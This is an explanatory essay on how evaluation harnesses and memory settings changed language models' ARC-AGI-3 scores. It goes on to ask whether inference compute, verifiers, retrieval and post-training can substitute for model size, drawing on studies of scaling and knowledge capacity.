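Reasoning and using software tools don't count as moves, so a model can do as much of either as its budget allows without losing points. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, which makes a score of 100% harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier than the hidden ones according to the paper, but harder than the semi-private set according to the foundation's testing policy. The two models with published scores on both sets did better on the public games, which fits the paper's description. Either way, scores on the two sets can't be compared directly.

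### What the harness forgets

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had finished much longer commercial games, so they looked at how it played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness.

The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or conclusions behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The second was rolling truncation, which deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. People need around 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game, and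 a model that is still exploring may need many more, by which point it can no longer see what its first moves did.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning passes the model's earlier private reasoning back to it with each new observation. Compaction replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary, as in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It needed less reasoning before each move because it no longer had to rediscover the rules.

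OpenAI has an interest in the result because it makes the model and sells access to it through the interface that the article recommends to developers. It also ran the test itself, on games that anyone can study. These are better reasons to doubt either score than to doubt the difference between them, since both runs used the same model and games. OpenAI did not report a score for each setting alone, so its result doesn't show which setting mattered more.

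### The same model under two harnesses

The foundation later ran a similar comparison on hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores for OpenAI's next flagship model on the semi-private set. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

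| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. In games that Astra solved under both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and took less than a third of the time.

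Neither harness gave Astra any information about the rules of a game. The adapter gave it back more of what it had already seen and thought. The gain is therefore easier to credit to the model than the gains in some of the repeated-attempt tests, where the software also showed models whether their answers were right. The gain counts as elicitation under the definition used here, because the model could already play these games but poor memory had kept it from doing so reliably.

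If the lowest setting, shown in the bottom row of the table, turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to retain. The 61.5-point gain in that row would then have to come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation, so losing old moves may lower the score more than losing old reasoning. Testing each feature alone would show which matters more.

Scores on the Standard harness are also irregular. They fall steadily from maximum to low effort, then double when the effort drops to none. ARC Prize publishes single runs rather than averages, so luck plays some part, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 17.7 points. Even if Astra got either a perfect score or zero on each of the 55 games, chance differences between two runs would have a standard deviation of only about 8 points. Without private reasoning, Astra may also have done its thinking in its visible replies,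 which the Standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it might have done a little of its thinking in private, which the harness would have discarded. Nobody has tested this, but comparing the length of Astra's visible replies at the two settings would be a simple first test.

### World models written during a task

What a model remembers matters so much in these games because the model has to work out the rules as it plays. Earlier models often failed to do this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and records of reasoning by two models from the first half of 2026 that both scored below 1%. The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out how that effect fitted into the game. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that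 another key poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to aim the container and reproduce the target pattern.

A correct result could also hide a wrong model of the game. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error happened to do no harm there. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into place, Opus 4.7 kept using the theory and never recovered.

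GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea without committing to it, and it compared a single game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model. OpenAI's finding suggests another cause, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move would also keep starting over. Both explanations could be true, and we can't tell them apart from the replays alone.

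Astra's notes were much more precise. It invented a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to list a sequence of changes to two mechanisms, where 8 and 10 were the numbers of their colours. Another line gave the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, Astra wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The notes therefore covered both parts of a world model, the state and how actions change it.

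The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat rules and another for guards on patrol. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize cautions that results from this harness measure the model together with its tools, and that the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

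A world model written in text differs from one stored in a network's parameters, such as Othello-GPT's. Othello-GPT learned the rules of Othello during training, and researchers need probes to read the board from its activations. Astra learned the rules of each new game while playing it, without any change to its parameters. What it learned was in the text, which anyone could read and Astra could correct by rewriting a line. But Astra may lose a rule as soon as the harness removes the message containing it from the context, while no memory setting could erase the rules stored in Othello-GPT's parameters.

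Written programs are also more coherent. Unlike the networks trained on taxi routes, a program that takes a board and a move and returns the next board can't treat the same position differently depending on how the player reached it, because its input doesn't include the earlier moves. Its rule may be wrong, but it will apply that rule consistently, and comparing its output with the real game can reveal the mistake.

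The notes lie outside the network, so they are not a world model in the sense used so far. The network needs general knowledge from its training to write them, and it has to read them and represent their contents in its activations before they can affect a move. It is more accurate to say that the network and the harness together have a world model. Some developers now design for this. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness in which a model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own prompt as it plays.

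It is also unclear how closely Astra follows its notes. Researchers could test this by swapping the coordinates of two controls in the notes and seeing whether the next click goes to the wrong one. Intervening on text is easier than intervening on activations, but ARC Prize reported no such test. The harness comparison shows that Astra needs its memory in general, but not that it relies on any particular line. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher scores, is also harder to examine because some of the memory it keeps is private reasoning that outsiders can't read.

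### Two views of a fair test

ARC Prize originally reported official scores only from a minimal harness. It argued that a generally intelligent system should handle a new task without special preparation, as the human testers did, and that a harness can contain much of its designer's intelligence. To demonstrate the second point, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

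In a more serious attempt, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on all 25. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. This example only partly supports that conclusion, because neither game was among the three that the researchers had built for. Unless they knew the first game from somewhere else, their harness carried over to one new game and failed on another.

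OpenAI argues that testers should test a model with the settings people actually use. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning. A harness that removes it puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for, so a low score may be a poor guide to how the model performs for customers. On this view, a shared interface suits some models better than others.

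The two sides have moved closer together. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied to OpenAI in comments quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every user of a company's interface. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but said the difference was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes labeled scores from both harnesses.

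The Standard harness is better for comparing how well models manage with little support, and the Provider Adapter is better for predicting how well a model could perform for a customer. Mixing their scores causes confusion. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

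### Better models on the same interface

Even 62.7% is eight times Sol's score, and a change of harness doesn't explain the difference. The table shows how scores on the semi-private set rose during 2026 with ARC Prize's own minimal harness. On 1 June, ARC Prize changed the wording of its system prompt, the instructions given at the start of each game.

| Model | Developer | System prompt | Score (%) |
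|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Original | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Original | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Original | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Original | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Revised | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Revised | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Revised | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Revised | 62.7 |

The original prompt mentioned that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but it didn't suggest writing anything besides a move. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that models from OpenAI and Google often replied with just the name of an action, so they had no notes to use on later turns. The revised prompt explicitly invites models to write such notes. ARC Prize did not retest the six models it had already tested, because that would have cost about $40,000, so their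 scores may be too low by an unknown amount.

This doesn't undermine the later part of the trend. The foundation had already revised the prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, which still scored only 1.5%. Less than two months later, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the foundation tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the software explains part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5. Comparisons between models from the same company are less affected, and both companies' scores rose steeply. Spending also varied. The foundation's policy limits a run to $10,000, but all of Astra's runs cost more, up to nearly five times the limit. Strict enforcement would have lowered the score of any model whose games it cut short. The limit probably didn't lower Opus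 4.8's score much, since its run was also allowed to exceed it.

In OpenAI's own test, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games with the same two features. The sets of games differ, but if the public ones are easier, the comparison understates how much better Astra is. So a good harness didn't make up for the weaker model. The harness's effect also depends on the model and how it is run, so no fixed share of a score comes from the software. For Astra, the adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort.

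Newer models may score higher partly because developers trained them on similar games, on purpose or not, and not only because they reason better in general. Something similar seems to have happened with the foundation's earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although the prompt never gave the code, which suggests that it had seen many such puzzles in training. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

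Outside developers have built many harnesses for these games, but we can't determine how much a harness adds from most of their scores. The developers can usually test only on the public games, as was the case for the agents in *Schema* (2026), and the foundation doesn't verify entries on its community leaderboard by default. The official competition is better controlled because it uses hidden games. A team from Tufa Labs, one of the winners of its first milestone prize, used a light harness that just deletes old messages. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the team attributes its gains to better base models and the ability to process images rather than to hand-built tools.

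## Can better access make up for a smaller model?

A better harness improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but Sol still did far worse than GPT-6 Astra. Astra may simply be larger, but outsiders can't check because the developers of leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, training compute or the amount of training text. Evidence that access, rather than size, limits what a model can do therefore has to come mostly from open models and from older closed ones whose developers published these numbers.

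### What counts as size

Size usually means the number of parameters. But people also use the word for the amount of training text, or for training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that training took. A standard approximation relates the three:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the number of arithmetic operations. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, as does training one with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. The models are about the same size by training compute, but the second has more than five times as many parameters.

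Even the parameter count can be ambiguous. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has a total count and a smaller active count. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI tested models on obscure facts, such as the year a museum was founded. Among 41 open mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, and the active count for 41%.

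Li also used scores to estimate the size of closed models. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 1.3 trillion, and for the later Opus 4.8 it was 236 billion. Li thinks Opus 4.8 scored lower because it refused to answer more often, not because the network had shrunk. If so, a change in how often a model refuses can alter its estimated size more than fivefold.

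### Measuring access in units of training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit for comparing the benefits of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. Suppose one of these methods raises a model's score on a test. If the model was trained with compute C, and a model without the method would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the method improves the score on this test as much as using five times the training compute would.

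In a 2021 experiment, Cobbe and colleagues gave GPT-3 models school-level word problems. They fine-tuned a copy of the model as a verifier, which estimated how likely a solution was to be correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the software submitted the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, a model of roughly 6 billion parameters outscored one with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each problem took about 200 times as much compute as before.

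Most of the surveyed methods had a gain above 5 on some test, and several had a gain above 20, but the gains varied greatly from task to task. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the largest GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It gained nothing in translation, even though it had a translation program.

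Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they give several reasons to distrust individual figures. The definition assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as their compute allowed, and often they hadn't. All the GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two per parameter for the largest. A better-trained large model would have been harder to beat, so the figure of 26 is probably too high. A gain can also be large because extra training compute barely helps on a particular test. For one combination of cleaner training data and majority voting, their extrapolation gave a gain of 1,200,000, and they concede that some of their estimates look implausible. The measure has no meaning for tasks that no model can do unaided, such as those that require running code.

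Even an accurate figure would answer only part of the question. The verifier result shows that a small model with help can beat a large one without it. But someone choosing between two models can usually give both the same help, and Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often gain more from it. Chain of thought, for example, usually helped larger models more.

### More computation per answer or more parameters

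Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, compared the two ways of spending a fixed amount of computation. A developer can train a model with M times as many parameters on the same text, or keep the smaller model and let it compute for longer on each question. A token costs about 6N operations in training and 2N when the model is in use. For the same total cost, the smaller model can use k times its usual inference compute, where

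k = M + 3(M − 1) / R

R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime, divided by the number of training tokens. The first term reflects the larger model using M times as much compute to run. The second term spreads the compute saved on training over all the questions the smaller model will answer. Snell and colleagues compared one of Google's PaLM 2 models with a version that had about 14 times as many parameters, for three values of R.

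| Tokens generated per training token (R) | Inference compute the smaller model can afford (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times the usual amount |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

A model that will answer few questions can therefore afford a long search on each one, while a heavily used model can't.

They used 500 competition problems from MATH and sorted them into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 tries. They had fine-tuned this model to revise its answers and trained a verifier to guide its search. On easy and medium problems, and when R was low, the smaller model generally did better than the larger one. The larger model usually won on hard problems and when R was high. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute hardly helped.

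The comparison favoured the smaller model in some ways. The larger one gave a single answer to each problem with no search. The researchers also used the correct answers to sort the problems by difficulty, then picked the best search method for each level. They left the compute for the 2,048 tries out of the total. Some of the smaller model's success came from the extra fine-tuning, so access alone doesn't account for it. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected inference compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge a problem requires, so their results may not apply to questions of fact.

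Newer evidence also suggests that extra inference compute has limits. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models up to 10 million tokens per attempt on FrontierMath, the two oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later models. In the simulated attack on a company network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before using all of its 100 million tokens, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. So the older models could not catch up with the newer ones by using more tokens, at least with this software. We can't tell from this study whether the older models had too few parameters, because the newer ones also differ in their training.

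### The best score for a given training compute

Post-training is another way to get more out of a base model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a model can score after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for about 5,000 models, mostly from public leaderboards, and tested about 2,400 additional open models themselves. Many were different post-trained versions of the same base model.

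At each level of compute, they looked for the score that only 2% of models exceed. They preferred this to the highest score because a few unusual models can distort a maximum. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary, and its formula is

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

The score starts near y₀, rises with compute and levels off at y₀ + L, while a and b set where and how steeply it rises. The fitting procedure penalises the curve about 49 times as heavily for passing below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it, so about 98% of models end up beneath the curve. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the fitted scores are 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

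To test whether the curves last, they fitted each one to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the share can't exceed 100%, so even a curve that is far too high misses by only two points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Including compute improves the prediction, but this measure can't show by how much.

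Base models' scores rose much less steadily with training compute than the upper edge of post-trained models' scores, and a base model with more compute often scored below one with less. A likely reason is that base models differ in how well they follow a test's instructions and format, and good post-training removes much of that difference. This would explain why base models were already near the upper edge on MMLU-Pro but far below it on the hardest MATH problems and on following instructions. The upper edge of many models' scores also varies less than any one model's score, so it would look steadier even if post-training had revealed no hidden ability.

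Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. A base model's score can badly understate how well it will do after post-training, especially in mathematics. But good post-training produces higher scores when the base model was trained with more compute, so it doesn't remove the advantage of scale.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also estimated the boundary by parameter count and release date. The table shows their results for models with 13 billion parameters in 2022 and 2026, the first and last years of their data.

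| Test | Earliest models (%) | Latest models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 3 | 94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 52 |

They conclude that scale still limits knowledge, while small models have nearly reached the top score in mathematics. That fairly describes the latest scores, but small models also more than tripled their score on the knowledge test. In both rows, the later models benefited from everything that had changed by then, including better pretraining.

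Another of their results suggests that pretraining mattered. When they compared models by training compute instead of parameter count, the recent gains on the hardest MATH problems came mainly from high-compute models, with little sign of improvement at lower compute. A 13-billion-parameter model counts as high-compute if its developers trained it on enough tokens. Small models may therefore have caught up in mathematics partly because developers used much more compute to train them.

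### What access cannot supply

Repeated attempts help only if the model has a reasonable chance of success on each one. Suppose a small model gets 258 tries at a problem and software can check its answers. If it solves the problem once in 370 tries on average, it has about an even chance of succeeding. If it solves the problem once in a million tries, the chance is 0.03%, and it would need about 693,000 tries for an even chance. This is probably why Snell and colleagues saw so little improvement on the hardest problems. Written reasoning can work better than repeated guessing because it replaces one unlikely step with several likelier ones, but the model must still be able to carry out those steps.

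A fact the model never stored is a harder limit. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies, such as one for Anya Briar Forger, to measure how much a network can store. They measured this in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Specifying an employer drawn at random from 263 companies takes log₂ 263, or about 8 bits. Specifying a birth date drawn at random from 67,200 takes about 16 bits. Anya's six details total about 47 bits. The city where she works adds none because it follows from her employer.

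Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits after training reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, so a model compressed this way may lose facts it had learned.

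Most models should then have plenty of room for well-known facts, yet they lack many obscure ones. The training data may be the cause. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the network's capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With the same number of parameters, it fell by only a factor of two when every useful text began with a marker, much like the name of a reliable website.

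For real models, Li found a strong link between parameter count and knowledge of obscure facts. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Models of the same size gained only about 0.13 points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li compared this with the 1.3 points a month implied by the Densing Law, which claims that the ability a model gets from each parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li concludes that developers can fit more reasoning into the same number of parameters, but not more facts. This could explain why small models improved on MMLU-Pro, if its questions reward reasoning as well as recall.

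Li's choice of questions probably exaggerates the link with size. To sort the questions by difficulty, Li used six models of increasing size and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This removed ambiguous questions, but it also removed questions on which size didn't help. Larger models also often train on more text, so the link doesn't show the effect of parameter count alone.

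In Li's data, written reasoning also improved recall by an average of 2.3 points across 30 comparisons of the same model with and without it. By Li's estimate of the effect of size, that is equivalent to having 1.4 times as many parameters. The largest gain, 17.3 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, is equivalent to about 12 times as many. But some models did worse with reasoning, probably because they refused to answer more often, and reasoning didn't help on the most obscure questions.

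Other studies find a larger role for reasoning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. In leading models, 10% to 20% of the facts tested were accessible only with reasoning, although none of the questions needed more than one step. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also reports that reasoning brings out answers that were otherwise practically unreachable, and offers two explanations. Writing down related facts can help the model recall the right one, and the extra tokens give the network more computation regardless of their content.

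Even so, a museum's founding year doesn't follow from anything else the model knows, so unless training stored it, the model can only guess.

### Help from outside the model

A document can supply the year immediately. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment by Borgeaud and colleagues in which a model consulted a database of text while predicting the next token. With the database, a model with 172 million parameters predicted one collection of text better than a model with 7.5 billion parameters without it, a compute-equivalent gain of 43. On two other collections the database made almost no difference, presumably because it contained less text relevant to them.

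The whole system gained the extra facts in this case, but they were in the database, not in the network. Disconnecting the database would remove them, and a false entry in it could lead to a false answer. Similarly, a language model connected to a chess program can play very strong chess, but its wins don't show that the network can follow the game. This distinction matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know what a network represents, or to anyone who plans to use the model without the database, though it matters little to a customer who wants a correct answer.

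The model still has to detect when it needs outside help, make the right request and use the result. Davidson and colleagues note that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Outside help can replace a lot of stored knowledge, but a model may need to be a certain size or have the right training to benefit.

### Finding the limit on a given task

The limit on a task is whatever has to improve before the model can do better. Researchers can find it with a controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time.

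Parameter count most clearly limits a network when it has to memorise more than it can hold. Suppose a network with 100 million parameters has to learn the biographies of 20 million invented people. Each biography takes about 50 bits, including the name, so the total is about a billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network can store about a fifth of that. No prompt could recover the rest, and longer training probably wouldn't help much. A network with 500 million parameters could hold nearly all of it.

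GPT-3's training was the limit when it failed to name Daphne Barrington from a description of her film. Training on text that gives the fact in both directions, from her name to the film and from the film to her name, would probably help. More parameters or attempts probably wouldn't, because the largest version already had ample room for one more fact.

Access is the limit when a programmer gives a model only one attempt at a bug it can fix only occasionally, even though the project's tests could pick out a working fix from many attempts. If someone asks what a committee decided yesterday, the model needs the minutes of the meeting, and neither greater size nor more earlier training can replace them.

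Many real tasks are limited by several things at once. To recall an obscure scientist's work, a model must have seen it often enough in training and have enough parameters to store it, and it may need to reason before it can retrieve it. Researchers can at least compare versions of open models that differ in size or training, but outsiders studying a closed model can mostly change only the access. If every method fails, they can't tell whether the model has too few parameters, had the wrong training, or needs a method nobody has tried.
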